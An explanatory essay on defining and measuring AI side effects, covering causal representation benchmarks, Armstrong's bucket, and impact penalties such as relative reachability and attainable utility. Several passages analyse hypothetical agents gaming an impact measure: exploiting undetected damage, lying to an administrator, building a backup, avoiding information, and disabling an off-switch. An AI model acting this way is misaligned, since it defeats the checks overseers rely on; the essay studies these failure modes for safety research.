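The causal structure in this test was also synthetic, although the images were real, because a computer set the five inputs according to a causal graph the researchers had invented. The results therefore concern the mixing function, the step from inputs to images, and don't show whether assumptions about causal structure hold in nature. They are still discouraging for a household robot, because the tunnel was a simpler setting than a home. It had only five variables, the learner knew how many there were, and the researchers could intervene on each one separately.

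### Recovery in simulated scenes

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that uses realistic computer-generated images and videos of physical processes, people, robots and traffic. The researchers wrote the causal model behind each scene, so they know the true variables. They compared four methods on images of a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and light bending when passing between materials.

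| Method | Average MCC | Average $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning with the true variables as labels | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| Sufficient change, which needs many varied environments | 0.577 | 0.913 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.432 | 0.973 |
| Multiview | 0.400 | 0.845 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.256 | 0.322 |

The method that relies on sparsity came last, but the comparison isn't a fair test because the causal graphs had not been made sparse. The score does show the risk of applying the method to a scene without knowing whether its causal graph is sparse, as a robot in an unfamiliar room would. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments for the sufficient-change method, that method's MCC clearly improved. On two sets of videos, a method with a sparsity constraint did best of five, but it scored only 0.25 on each.

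Newer scores on the same benchmark show a similar gap between the two measures. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, contrastive learning has an MCC of 0.36 and an $R^2$ of 0.92 on one task, and an MCC of 0.62 and an $R^2$ of 0.94 on another. The learned representation contains most of the information about the true variables, but it doesn't separate them well enough to count them reliably.

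Two other results from 2026 are much better. *TRACE* (2026) presents a method for mechanisms that change gradually. Its test uses video of a simulated cart balancing a pole, in settings that each differ from a common starting point by one causal link. The MCC was 0.970 for the cart's position and the pole's angle, the two variables visible in a single frame. The method also estimated how strongly each setting's mechanisms applied at each moment, and these estimates correlated with the true values at 0.95. The estimates are close to what a side-effect count needs, because they track changes in the mechanisms themselves.

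*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses 10,000 rendered images of balls on trays and a seesaw. Two variables affect a third, which affects a fourth, and the method recovered exactly these causal links from images reduced to 256 black or white pixels. Both successes involve a handful of variables in simulated scenes, and the cart's settings were designed to satisfy the conditions of the theorem behind the method tested on it. They show that recovery can work well when the assumptions hold, but the light tunnel results leave in doubt whether they hold for real cameras.

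Supervised learning did well in both the light tunnel and CausalVerse, so a designer could avoid most of the difficulty by labelling the vases, cups and lamps in a set of training images. But people would then be choosing the variables, and the definition would no longer satisfy the third premise.

### Adapting to a change

The best-known argument that causal models should transfer well comes from an experiment in the 2019 paper by Bengio and colleagues. Suppose $A$ causes $B$, and each variable can take $N$ values. A model with the correct causal direction learns $P(A)$ and $P(B \mid A)$, while a reversed model learns $P(B)$ and $P(A \mid B)$. With plenty of data, both predict equally well.

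The researchers then changed $P(A)$ and trained both models on new examples, one at a time. They set $N = 10$ and repeated this for 100 original distributions with 100 changes to each, or 10,000 runs in all. The correct model adapted faster. The gap was largest during the first 10 to 20 examples and disappeared once both models had enough data.

They explain the result by counting parameters. A distribution over $N$ values has $N - 1$ free parameters, because the probabilities must add up to 1. In the correct model only $P(A)$ is out of date, so it has to relearn $N - 1$ parameters. In the reversed model both parts are out of date. $P(B)$ has $N - 1$ parameters and $P(A \mid B)$ has $N(N-1)$, which gives

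$$(N - 1) + N(N - 1) = N^2 - 1.$$

For $N = 10$, the correct model has to relearn 9 parameters and the reversed model 99. The advantage is smaller if the change affects $P(B \mid A)$ instead, because the correct model then has to relearn 90.

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that this explanation is incomplete. The standard guarantees for this kind of training depend on how far the parameters have to move, and usually not on how many have to move. If $\theta^{(0)}$ is a model's starting point and $\theta^*$ the nearest solution that fits the new data, then the distance that matters is

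$$\delta = \lVert \theta^{(0)} - \theta^* \rVert^2.$$

When the change affects the cause, they prove that $\delta$ is at least $N$ times larger for the reversed model, so the original result stands. When the change instead overrides the effect so that it no longer depends on the cause, either model can have the shorter distance. In simulations with 20 values per variable and random distributions drawn as in the 2019 experiment, the reversed model adapted faster to these changes. The correct model was still faster on average over an equal mix of both kinds of change, but its advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers drew the distributions to treat cause and effect symmetrically. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) reports a similar limit in models with an added sensitive attribute, where the causal model adapts faster only if the change is within a certain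 range.

A learner that uses adaptation speed to choose the direction of its causal arrows, as Bengio and colleagues proposed, could miscount side effects. Overriding the effect changes one mechanism in the correct model and two in the reversed model, but the reversed model may still adapt faster. A learner that saw mostly changes of this kind could therefore choose the reversed model and count each change twice.

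### Learning from a few new examples

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies the value of causal knowledge when there is a lot of data from an old setting and a little from a new one. Suppose a hospital wants to predict skin cancer in a new group of patients. A model could use only the causes of the disease, whose relation to the disease should stay the same. It could also use a symptom, which would improve its predictions unless the symptom looks different in the new group.

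For linear models with enough old data and a limited shift in the inputs, a learner can pick the best candidate from $n$ new examples if the others' errors are larger by at least about

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{n}.$$

Below that gap, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the list of candidates. Halving the gap therefore doubles the number of examples the learner needs. Large changes to mechanisms produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when a lot has changed. A robot moving between two similar kitchens may gain little from it. Kostin and colleagues also note that, on realistic benchmarks, plain training often beats methods that look for stable relationships. One reason is that the stable inputs can be poor predictors.

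*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where only one new example is available. It divides the latent variables into those that stay within the range of the training data and those that move outside it, and assumes that the answer depends only on the variables that stay within range. If the variables that move outside it affect few enough pixels, a model can identify the others however large the change is. For example, a cow is still recognisable in front of a picture of the moon. If the change affects every pixel, as a new camera angle does, the model can identify them only if the change is moderate and the categories are easy to tell apart.

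By this account, a robot should cope with a new rug more easily than with evening light. The result doesn't cover objects themselves outside the training range, such as a kind of vase the robot has never seen.

### Actions on unfamiliar objects

In *Causal Triplet*, Liu, Alahi and colleagues (2023) tested transfer to new objects directly. A model receives two images, taken before and after an action such as opening, cleaning or breaking something, and has to name the action. The researchers produced 100,000 image pairs in simulated homes, with seven actions and 24 kinds of object, and took another 2,632 from videos of real kitchens. Some tests use new combinations of action and object, such as opening a drawer when the training images showed only doors being opened and drawers being closed. Others use kinds of object that never appeared in training.

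On simulated images of single objects, an ordinary neural network correctly identified 96% of actions for familiar combinations of object and action, but only 36% for new ones. It had been using the object to guess the action. A second classifier, trained on the network's internal description of the action, identified the object 87% of the time.

Information about the true structure improved accuracy. A penalty for changing parts of the network's representation that an action shouldn't affect raised accuracy to 47% on new combinations and from 48% to 54% on new objects, but it required labels stating which parts each action affects. In scenes with several objects, giving the network a mask marking the altered object raised accuracy on new objects from 30% to 42%. A method that had to find the objects by itself reached 21%, less than the ordinary network, but its image encoder was frozen while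 the ordinary network's was trained further.

Later work did much better on the same benchmark. Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, represent an action by the difference between the encoded images,

$$\delta_a = \phi(\tilde x) - \phi(x),$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder, $x$ the image from before the action and $\tilde x$ the image from after it. Anything the encoder represents identically in both images cancels out. Training also pushes the differences for the same action to be similar across objects, and pushes most of their entries towards zero. The table gives the best result for each kind of method.

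| Images | What is new | Ordinary network (2023) | Structured method without a mask (2023) | Delta embeddings (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | combinations | 36% | 47% | 95% |
| Single objects | objects | 48% | 54% | 75% |
| Several objects | objects | 30% | 21% | 48% |
| Real kitchens | objects | 17% | 27% | 34% |

Delta embeddings even beat the network that received the mask. But in real kitchens, they gave the wrong action for about two-thirds of image pairs with new objects and 41% of those with familiar ones.

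Little of the improvement came from sparsity. On single new objects, removing the sparsity penalty lowered accuracy from 75% to 73%, while removing the term that groups similar actions lowered it to 68%. With both removed, the model still scored 67%, compared with 47% for an ordinary classifier with a similar type of encoder. Subtracting the images appears to account for most of the gain. The sparsity assumption also made little difference when Lopez and colleagues predicted the effects of unfamiliar gene interventions.

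A model can do well at this task and still be bad at finding side effects. Alimisis and Diou deliberately make "open" look the same for a door and a box, but counting side effects requires knowing which of them the robot opened. For scenes with several objects, their model keeps only the image patches that changed most. If a robot opens a cupboard and nudges a cup, those patches will probably show the cupboard door and leave out the cup.

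### How errors affect the count

Suppose a robot's task is to move a cup. A careful robot moves only the cup, and a clumsy one also knocks over a vase. If we leave out the robot's own position, the correct count is 1 for the careful robot and 2 for the clumsy one, so the clumsy robot has an excess of 1. The table shows what happens if the learned model makes one error.

| Error | Count for the careful robot | Count for the clumsy robot | Clumsy robot's excess |
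|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Misses the change to the vase | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports a false change to a lamp in the clumsy run | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Splits the vase into two variables | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Merges the cup and vase into one variable | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixes the cup and vase across two variables | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Splitting a variable is the mildest of these errors. It exaggerates the damage to the vase but doesn't hide it, and splitting the cup would have no effect on the excess because both robots have to move it. Merging is much worse. The task already requires a change to the shared variable, so any damage to the vase adds nothing to the count. Mixing has the same result, and the example at the start of this section showed that a mixed model can have an MCC of 0.89 or even 0.99. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a count will be right.

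False changes become a problem as the number of mechanisms grows. If a room has 1,000 mechanisms and the model wrongly reports a change in 1% of the unchanged ones, each run will contain about ten false changes, give or take three. That variation would hide one extra real change in a clumsy run. Comparing the averages of about 80 careful runs and 80 clumsy ones would reveal the difference, but an accident that happens only once can't be averaged this way.

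The definition makes this worse by comparing each run with the lowest count that any successful policy achieves. Suppose someone estimates this minimum by trying 100 equally careful policies once each. A typical count will be 11, with one real change and ten false ones. The lowest of the 100 will be about 4, only because that run had unusually few errors. A typical careful robot will appear to have an excess of about 7.

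Missed changes can do more harm than their frequency suggests if an agent trains to lower the number of changes a model detects. Suppose there are 20 quick ways to clear a table, each of which breaks something, and the model detects the damage in 19 of them. The model is right 95% of the time, but the agent has a reason to learn the one way whose damage the model misses.

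## Whether excess changes are the effects people mean

If the first four premises are true, a robot has a correct causal model of its surroundings with undisputed variables, and it can work out the excess for anything it does. The fifth premise is that the changes behind this excess are the ones people mean by side effects. That holds in the room with the vase, but critics of impact measures have proposed harder cases.

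### The bucket of water

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, imagines a robot that has to wade through a shallow pool to reach its destination. A bucket of water stands at the front of the pool, and the robot will kick it in if it takes the fastest route. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people only want a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the kick by refilling the bucket from the pool. If they care about the salts, undoing it takes a lot of difficult work, and if they care about the exact molecules, it is impossible.

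The bucket might hold ordinary water, water that someone balanced carefully for an industrial purpose, or the water from the last bath the owner's husband took before he died. Armstrong's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The kick does the same thing to the bucket whichever water is in it.
2. Whether the robot may kick the bucket depends on which water is in it.
3. Only human preferences distinguish these cases.
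4. A robot that avoided every act that could be a terrible loss by somebody's standards would do nothing at all.
5. A measure that gives the right answers must therefore include some information about human preferences.

The fourth step shows why the robot can't solve the problem by always going around. A detour takes little effort here, but almost any act destroys something that somebody could have treasured, even if it is only the particular arrangement of dust on a floor being swept.

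To apply the definition, suppose the robot has time to go around the bucket. The model has variables for the robot's position, whether the bucket is upright and whether it still holds its water. For the industrial water, it also includes the quality of the factory's next batch and whether the factory can fill its order, and for the bath water, it includes the owner's grief. The detour changes only the robot's position.

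| Water in the bucket | Excess by the mechanism count | Excess by the variable count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water | 1 | 2 |
| Water balanced for a factory | 1 | 4 |
| The husband's bath, and the owner finds out | 1 | 3 |
| The husband's bath, and the owner never finds out | 1 | 2 |

The mechanism count is the same in every row, as Armstrong would expect. The variable count gives reason to doubt the third step, because the factory is a physical difference between the cases as well as a reason to care. This count also includes the owner's grief without requiring a value judgment, since a person's state of mind is a fact about the world.

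But the owner of an ordinary bucket may be mildly annoyed to find it empty. That annoyance would also add one variable, so the excess would be 3 whether the owner is annoyed or grieving. And if the owner of the bath water never finds out, the kick scores the same as spilling tap water, though many people would say the robot had destroyed something precious.

If the bucket blocks the only way into the pool, the excess is zero for all three kinds of water, just as it was for the vase in the only doorway. The definition therefore doesn't stop the robot from acting when it has to, but it also gives the robot no way to judge when crossing the pool isn't worth the loss.

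### Differences that affect the future

In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Donald Hobson tried to separate the cases without mentioning preferences. Suppose the robot tips out the bucket and refills it from the pool without anyone noticing, and water with slightly different salts will make a nuclear reactor explode. The bucket looks the same as before, but the consequences are very different.

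Hobson proposed comparing the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing, using only descriptions that are good for prediction. For example, you can predict a good deal about what the sand in a shaken box will do next from its total mass and average speed, but almost nothing from a scrambled code calculated from the position of one atom. The phase of the moon helps to predict both the output of tidal power stations and the migration of moths, so nearly every good description includes it. Most would also include whether a reactor is working, but would leave out the eddies in a pool.

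The robot would get one hour to act and another to reverse what it did. An action would count as reversible if the robot could use the second hour to bring the good descriptions back to roughly what they would otherwise have been. Hobson called this a rough sketch and would not have been surprised if no version of it worked.

Armstrong answered that people's idea of "acceptably similar" doesn't match such measures. Someone who just needs a liquid would accept a bucket of purple-tinted alcohol, while the widow would accept no substitute.

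Hobson's reply works for the reactor and probably for the factory, because the model predicts two different futures without anyone having to say that explosions are bad. Armstrong is right about the bath water, since almost nothing in the future depends on whose bath it was, apart from the owner's feelings. The alcohol case also supports Armstrong, because alcohol burns and evaporates more easily than water, so a predictive measure would register a substantial change even if the owner was happy with it.

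Hobson also suggested two simpler rules. The first was that an action and its reversal should make no difference worth tracking in the robot's model of the world. But what is worth tracking depends on what the robot is trying to do, so a robot that only crosses pools has no use for predictions about a factory. The second was that the robot should not knowably affect large amounts of energy. Energy is objective but a poor guide to importance. Deleting the only copy of a manuscript takes almost no energy, while warming a 50-cubic-metre pool by one degree takes about 58 kilowatt-hours.

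Another commenter, Michael Cohen, pointed to the cost of replacement. For most purposes a new bucket with the same salts is as good as the old one, so the loss is roughly what it costs to mix the salts again. This ranks an expensive mixture above a cheap one without using anybody's preferences, but it gives the wrong answer for the bath water, which anyone could cheaply replace with a chemically identical bucketful.

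### The butterfly and the hurricane

On AXRP, Filan compared a butterfly that alters the weather with a person who deliberately sends a hurricane into an important city, and asked what distinguishes the two except that people care about one of them. Palmer (2024) recounts the usual version of the butterfly effect, in which a flap in Brazil can set off a tornado in Texas within a week.

The mechanism count doesn't distinguish the two if each begins with a single push on the air. The variable count can, even though all the later weather is different in both cases, because $D(\pi)$ compares probabilities rather than outcomes. Suppose a city has a 1% chance of being hit by a hurricane in a certain week next year. A robot that scratches its elbow changes which storms form, but it is as likely to prevent a hurricane there as to cause one, so the chance stays at 1% and the distribution doesn't change.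 If the robot knows exactly how to twitch its elbow to bring a hurricane to the city, the chance might rise to 90%.

Hobson used the elbow example to make this point. Armstrong and Levinstein had made a similar one, noting that an AI can't predict chaotic processes precisely, which brings the probabilities with and without the AI closer together and helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. A value-free definition can therefore answer Filan's question if it counts variables and uses the probabilities of a forecaster with limited information. The limit is needed because, for a forecaster who knew the position of every air molecule, the innocent scratch would also determine whether the hurricane came.

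The choice of forecaster matters in another of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples. An AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. It serves apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason the voter votes for Alice, who wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, because many minor things could have swung the result. That seems right if the AI didn't know what effect the apricots would have. If it knew, serving them would raise Alice's chance of winning from about a half to nearly one, much as the deliberate twitch raised the chance of a hurricane.

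If the score uses the agent's own probabilities, the agent can lower it by avoiding information about what its actions will do. A designer could prevent this by using the same outside forecaster for every agent. That is a design choice, but it doesn't require an opinion about elections or cities.

Probabilities also help with the poison whose victims the AI can't identify. If it will kill one person at random out of a million, each person's risk rises by one in a million, which any practical minimum size would exclude. But a variable that counts deaths from the poison would go from zero to one.

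Steering a storm may become possible. Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, propose using small, well-timed disturbances to divert dangerous weather. They tested this in a deep-learning weather model on Hurricane Sandy, which struck the United States in 2012. Changing the air's temperature and humidity at two or three places, seven days before landfall, shifted the simulated track by about 322 kilometres. If this worked in the real atmosphere, changing both quantities at three places would have a mechanism count of six, the same as moving six cups.

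These disturbances are much larger than a wingbeat, since they warmed the air locally by roughly 7 to 10 degrees across the three weather events tested. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) reports that small changes that exploit chaos could not be found reliably, even when the storm model was assumed to be perfect.

### Equal counts and unequal importance

The variable count gives the main switch a higher score than the three cups, but it weights every variable equally. Suppose one hospital assistant program deletes the record of a patient's penicillin allergy, and another mistakenly sends a New Year greeting to 10,000 patients. The deletion directly changes one variable and may lead to a few dozen more changes, including the patient's death. The greeting gets a higher score because it changes at least 10,000 inboxes.

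The same difficulty arises in planning research. In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) count the statements about the world that differ between the start and the end of a plan. In their example, a truck can deliver two packages by either of two plans that take equally few actions. One plan leaves the truck at its last stop and changes six statements, while the other returns it to its starting point and changes four. They say the second plan may be better if the starting point is a depot, but the count would be the same if the starting point were an ordinary car park.

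Pozanco and colleagues suggest that future versions could let users say how important each statement is. In the discussion of Armstrong's bucket, Krakovna proposed two kinds of weight. One applies to the whole penalty, so that a robot can kick the bucket if it has to put out a fire at the other end of the pool. The other applies to particular outcomes and reflects what the contents of the bucket are worth. Krakovna thought a program might infer these preferences from the initial state of the world, without anyone having to state them. A measure with these weights might work well, but it would depend on human values.

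A count also gives improvements the same score as damage. A robot that turns off a gas ring on its way through a kitchen has an excess of one, and so does a robot that turns on a gas ring. Pozanco and colleagues assume that any change that isn't part of the goal is undesirable. This is a sensible default for a truck, but sometimes people want the extra change. The article *low impact* gives the example of an AI that has to shut down a nuclear plant, where people would want it to err on the side of preventing a radioactive release.

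Suppose a quick shutdown changes only the reactor's mechanism and contaminates 50 homes, while a careful one also closes a vent and contaminates none. By the mechanism count, closing the vent is a side effect and contaminating the homes is not. The variable count gets this case right, with 51 changes for the quick shutdown and two for the careful one.

### Lowering the count with one lever

An agent that tries to keep its count low has a reason to look for one action that completes the whole task. Suppose 50 machines in a factory have to be off overnight. The agent can flip the switch on each machine or cut the power to the building, which also stops 30 other devices, including the fire alarms and a refrigerator full of vaccines.

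| Method | Mechanism count | Variable count |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping 50 switches | 50 | 100 |
| Cutting the power to the building | 1 | 81 |

Cutting the power scores lower than flipping the switches on both the mechanism count and the variable count. Flipping the switches changes 100 variables (50 switches and 50 machines), while cutting the power changes 81 (one breaker, 50 machines and 30 other devices). Cutting the power is therefore the minimum, and flipping the switches has an excess of 49 by the mechanism count and 19 by the variable count. If the model treated each switch and its machine as one object, flipping the switches would have the lower variable count, at 50 compared with 81.

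An agent can also produce large effects from a small intervention by acting through people. For example, one that wants a thousand settings changed could tell an administrator a convincing lie. If the administrator is outside the agent's boundary, the agent directly changes only one belief, and the administrator, working as diligently as usual, changes the thousand settings.

The baseline also allows another way to lower the count. The *low impact* article describes a problem, which it credits to Armstrong, in which two AIs share a task and each will take over if the other does nothing. Each compares the world with one where it stays idle, finds that nearly everything would have happened anyway, and concludes that it has almost no impact, even though together they could have a very large one. An agent acting alone might therefore lower its count by building a backup that would take over if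 it stayed idle.

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to make such tricks difficult by using an enormous number of varied quantities, so that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. That may help against an AI that tries to take over the world, but cutting the factory's power really does disturb fewer things. *Safe impact measure* (Yudkowsky, 2015) requires that no low-impact action destroy a lot of value, and that false alarms not be so common that every strategy looks high-impact. Cutting the factory's power violates the first requirement, and adding variables until every such loss registers makes the second harder to meet.

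### Describing side effects and ranking them

Several of these objections are about which effects an agent should avoid, not which effects are side effects. A definition could label side effects correctly without helping to decide which ones to avoid. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a way to ensure "no important impact", which takes more than labels. They didn't care, for example, whether the atoms of the US president ended up slightly to the left. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* is less ambitious. It defines side effects as changes in the real world and notes that this doesn't separate negative ones from the rest.

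If the causal definition only has to describe side effects, the bucket is no longer a counterexample. The robot could have gone around it, so the spill was unnecessary whatever kind of water it held, and it is a side effect in all three cases. The same is true of the gas ring, the greeting and the deleted allergy record. Shah's objection to value-free impact measures doesn't apply to descriptive labels either.

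The factory is still a problem for the definition, because cutting the power has an excess of zero and so the silent fire alarms don't count as a side effect. This happens because the definition counts the smallest set of changes as the ones the task needed, so it ranks the possible policies by how many changes they make before it describes any of them.

One way to avoid this is to label as a side effect any change that at least one successful policy would have avoided:

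$$\text{avoidable}(\pi) = D(\pi) \setminus \bigcap_{\pi' \text{ achieves } G} D(\pi').$$

The fire alarms now count as a side effect, because flipping the individual switches would have left them on. But suppose a cook breaks three eggs from a box of twelve to make an omelette. The cook could have used any of the other nine, so each broken egg was avoidable and also counts as a side effect. That is wrong, and a definition has to get such plain cases right. We could fix it by treating the eggs as interchangeable, but somebody would have to decide that eggs are interchangeable and family photographs are not, which is Armstrong's point about what people consider acceptably similar.

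A long description needs some ranking, even if it is correct. The *low impact* article suggests that a measure that can't be trusted to guide an AI's actions might still be used to show operators a plan's largest effects, so they can decide which to allow. Suppose a program lists 1,000 side effects in random order, including the deleted allergy record. An operator who reads 20 entries has a 2% chance of seeing it. Sorting the list by the number of variables affected would put the New Year greeting first. For a robot crossing a room, the list might contain only the vase and a scuff on the floor, and the operator could judge both without a ranking.

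## Measures based on lost options, and how much human input remains

The mechanism count gives a moved vase and a broken vase the same score, although only the moved one can be put back. Two measures from 2018 and 2019 instead score an agent by comparing the options that remain after it acts with those that would remain under a baseline.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It starts with how easily an agent can get from one state of the world, $x$, to another, $y$:

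$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x; y)}\right].$$

Here $N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps the policy $\pi$ takes, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes distant states count for less. If $\gamma$ is 1, $R$ is the probability of ever reaching $y$. The penalty is the average loss of reachability in the current state $s$, compared with the baseline state $s'$:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\right).$$

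Suppose a robot can be on either side of a room and a vase can be intact or broken, which makes four states. With $\gamma = 1$, all four are reachable at the start. Breaking the vase makes two of them unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5, while the detour adds no penalty. If the room has more vases, breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking a tenth raises it to 0.999. Each vase adds half as much as the one before, so a robot whose task requires some breakage has less reason to spare the next object. The mechanism count, by contrast, adds one for every vase.

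Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the most reward the agent could collect for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The average change across $n$ goals is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\right|.$$

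Suppose the goals are putting flowers in the vase, reaching the window and turning on the lamp, and their values are 10, 8 and 6 if the robot does nothing. Hitting the vase lowers the first value to zero, for a penalty of 10/3, or about 3.3. Steering around it might delay each goal slightly, lowering each value by 0.1, for a penalty of 0.1. The 2019 version also divides the penalty by the total value available when the agent does nothing, so the units of the goals don't matter.

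The absolute value penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues chose it because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not cover that.

### Tests from 2018 to 2020

The 2019 paper tested both measures in five small grid worlds. The last column of the table applies the mechanism count to the same worlds.

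| Behaviour to avoid | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | Mechanism count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck | avoids it | avoids it | allows it |
| Bumping into a person | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it |
| Disabling an off-switch | avoids it | allows it | allows it |
| Putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt | avoids it | encourages it | avoids it |
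| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it |

The crate blocks the robot's way, so the robot has to push it. Pushing it to the side and pushing it into the corner, where it gets trapped, change the same two mechanisms, the robot's position and the crate's. Both options therefore have zero excess, but the path that traps the crate is shorter. In the off-switch test, the agent can finish its task only by disabling the switch, so disabling it belongs to the smallest sufficient set. The desired behaviour, however, is to accept being switched off and leave the task unfinished.

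The results reflect design choices more than which idea is better. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it penalised gains and used their baseline. Their own method passed the off-switch test only when the agent planned ahead with a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned by trial and error failed.

They also found that as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. They think this works because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting a few random ones often protects the one people care about. This is encouraging for a value-free measure, but the test worlds had only dozens of states.

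Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used SafeLife, whose worlds have billions of states. They scored side effects by how much an agent disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. Depending on the task, an agent whose penalty used a single auxiliary goal caused 28% to 75% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39% of that agent's side effects and earned 11% more reward.

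They also tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, which is close to counting changed variables against a starting-state baseline. It prevented more side effects than attainable utility on two of the three tasks where little changed by itself, but the agent earned less reward. In the world with random cells, that agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues gave the idea a firmer basis by defining side effects in terms of the agent's ability to do later tasks. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. Their method rewards the agent for staying able to reach a randomly drawn goal state, and in deterministic worlds it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to language-model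 agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers such as smaller models.

Measuring lost options also helps in the factory example, where cutting the power scored lower than flipping 50 switches. The power cut permanently spoils the vaccines, while the switches can all be turned back on in the morning. But the fire alarms can be turned back on too, so with $\gamma = 1$ a night without them adds no penalty unless the model predicts a fire.

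*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. A robot that locks its owner out of the house but keeps a key may lose none of its options. Klassen and colleagues tried to address this in planning by measuring what other agents could still achieve, but someone must then specify who those agents are and what they might want. An article from the Future of Life Institute adds that people may care about effects that don't reduce future options. For example, a robot that frightens a child for a minute may leave every later state as reachable as before.

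### Whether impact is about the world

Turner came to think that impact is a change in how well agents can get what they want, and that a measure of it shouldn't be based on effects in the world at all. Turner predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to you if you had no idea what anything was made of but could still go about your day. By contrast, rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world enormously but matter to no one. If so, even a perfect list of changed mechanisms would not measure impact.

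These examples make a good case for why changes matter to people, but they don't show that a program can measure impact without a description of the world, because the program still has to represent its goals somehow. Suppose one model has a single state for a broken vase, while another has 99, one for each arrangement of the pieces, and the robot can turn any arrangement into any other. If we ignore the robot's position, breaking the vase makes one of two states unreachable in the first model and one of 100 in the second. The relative reachability penalty, with $\gamma = 1$, falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

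Random auxiliary goals have the same problem. If each goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every final state, breaking the vase lowers the best attainable reward by an average of 0.17 in the first model and 0.0001 in the second. The mechanism count is one in both models because a single variable still represents the vase's condition.

In the discussion of Armstrong's bucket of water, Turner replied that the auxiliary goals can refer to what the agent's sensors record, so nobody has to decide whether molecules matter. Krakovna answered that the measure is independent of the representation only among representations consistent with the true human reward. If a widow treasures the water from her husband's last bath, a model that records only the volume of water can't represent what she wants. A designer who doesn't know her preferences can't check whether the model is good enough,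 and the measure may give the same penalty for spilling treasured and ordinary water. If the designer uses her preferences to choose the auxiliary goals, the measure depends on human values.

Krakovna's reply is convincing if the aim is to catch the side effects people care about. But Turner had a narrower aim, which was to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get it to do what they want. A model might be good enough for that even if it couldn't distinguish one bucket of water from another.

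### Learned variables as goals

Learned causal variables could supply the states or goals these measures need. The original form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a room with 20 objects that can each be in two conditions has about a million states. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states instead. One way to choose them is to make each value of each variable in a causal model a goal, such as "the vase is intact". That gives 40 goals for the 20 objects. Each broken vase removes one goal, so the penalty no longer levels off as more vases break.

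Krakovna and colleagues gave a reason to expect such simple goals to cover many complicated ones. If an agent avoids breaking either of two vases, it can still do a task that needs both. In the 2020 SafeLife experiments, the auxiliary goal was already a learned variable, the output of an encoder trained on what the agent saw while moving at random. That encoder had no causal structure, and nobody seems to have tested whether a causal one would do better.

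Some errors in the learned variables would matter less here than in a count. Suppose a cup and a vase can each be in ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and a fall leaves the vase stuck at 0. With the correct variables, the robot loses 9 of 20 goals, or 45%. If the model has learned the sum and difference of the two positions instead, the robot loses 18 of 38, or 47%. When variables were mixed in this way, the damage did not raise the count at all, because moving the cup had already changed both variables.

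Other errors affect these measures just as much. If the model has no variable for a vase, there is no goal for it, and a model that describes the broken pieces in great detail still makes the loss of the vase count for less. These measures are also more sensitive to mistakes about mechanisms, because they depend on what the agent could do much later. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can glue a vase back together, the penalty for breaking it is close to zero. In the SafeLife tests, Turner and colleagues found that encoders with more dimensions usually led to more side effects, apparently because the agent learned the resulting goals' values poorly.

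### Some human preferences but not all

Armstrong and Krakovna both accept a measure that uses some human values but not all of them. Armstrong holds that low impact requires some human preferences, because of cases like the bucket. It doesn't require all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. Krakovna holds that a measure can depend on human values as long as it needs less human input than learning them in full. On AXRP she was unsure whether this would be easier than learning all human values, but suggested that a separate low-impact term would make an agent's reward easier to interpret.

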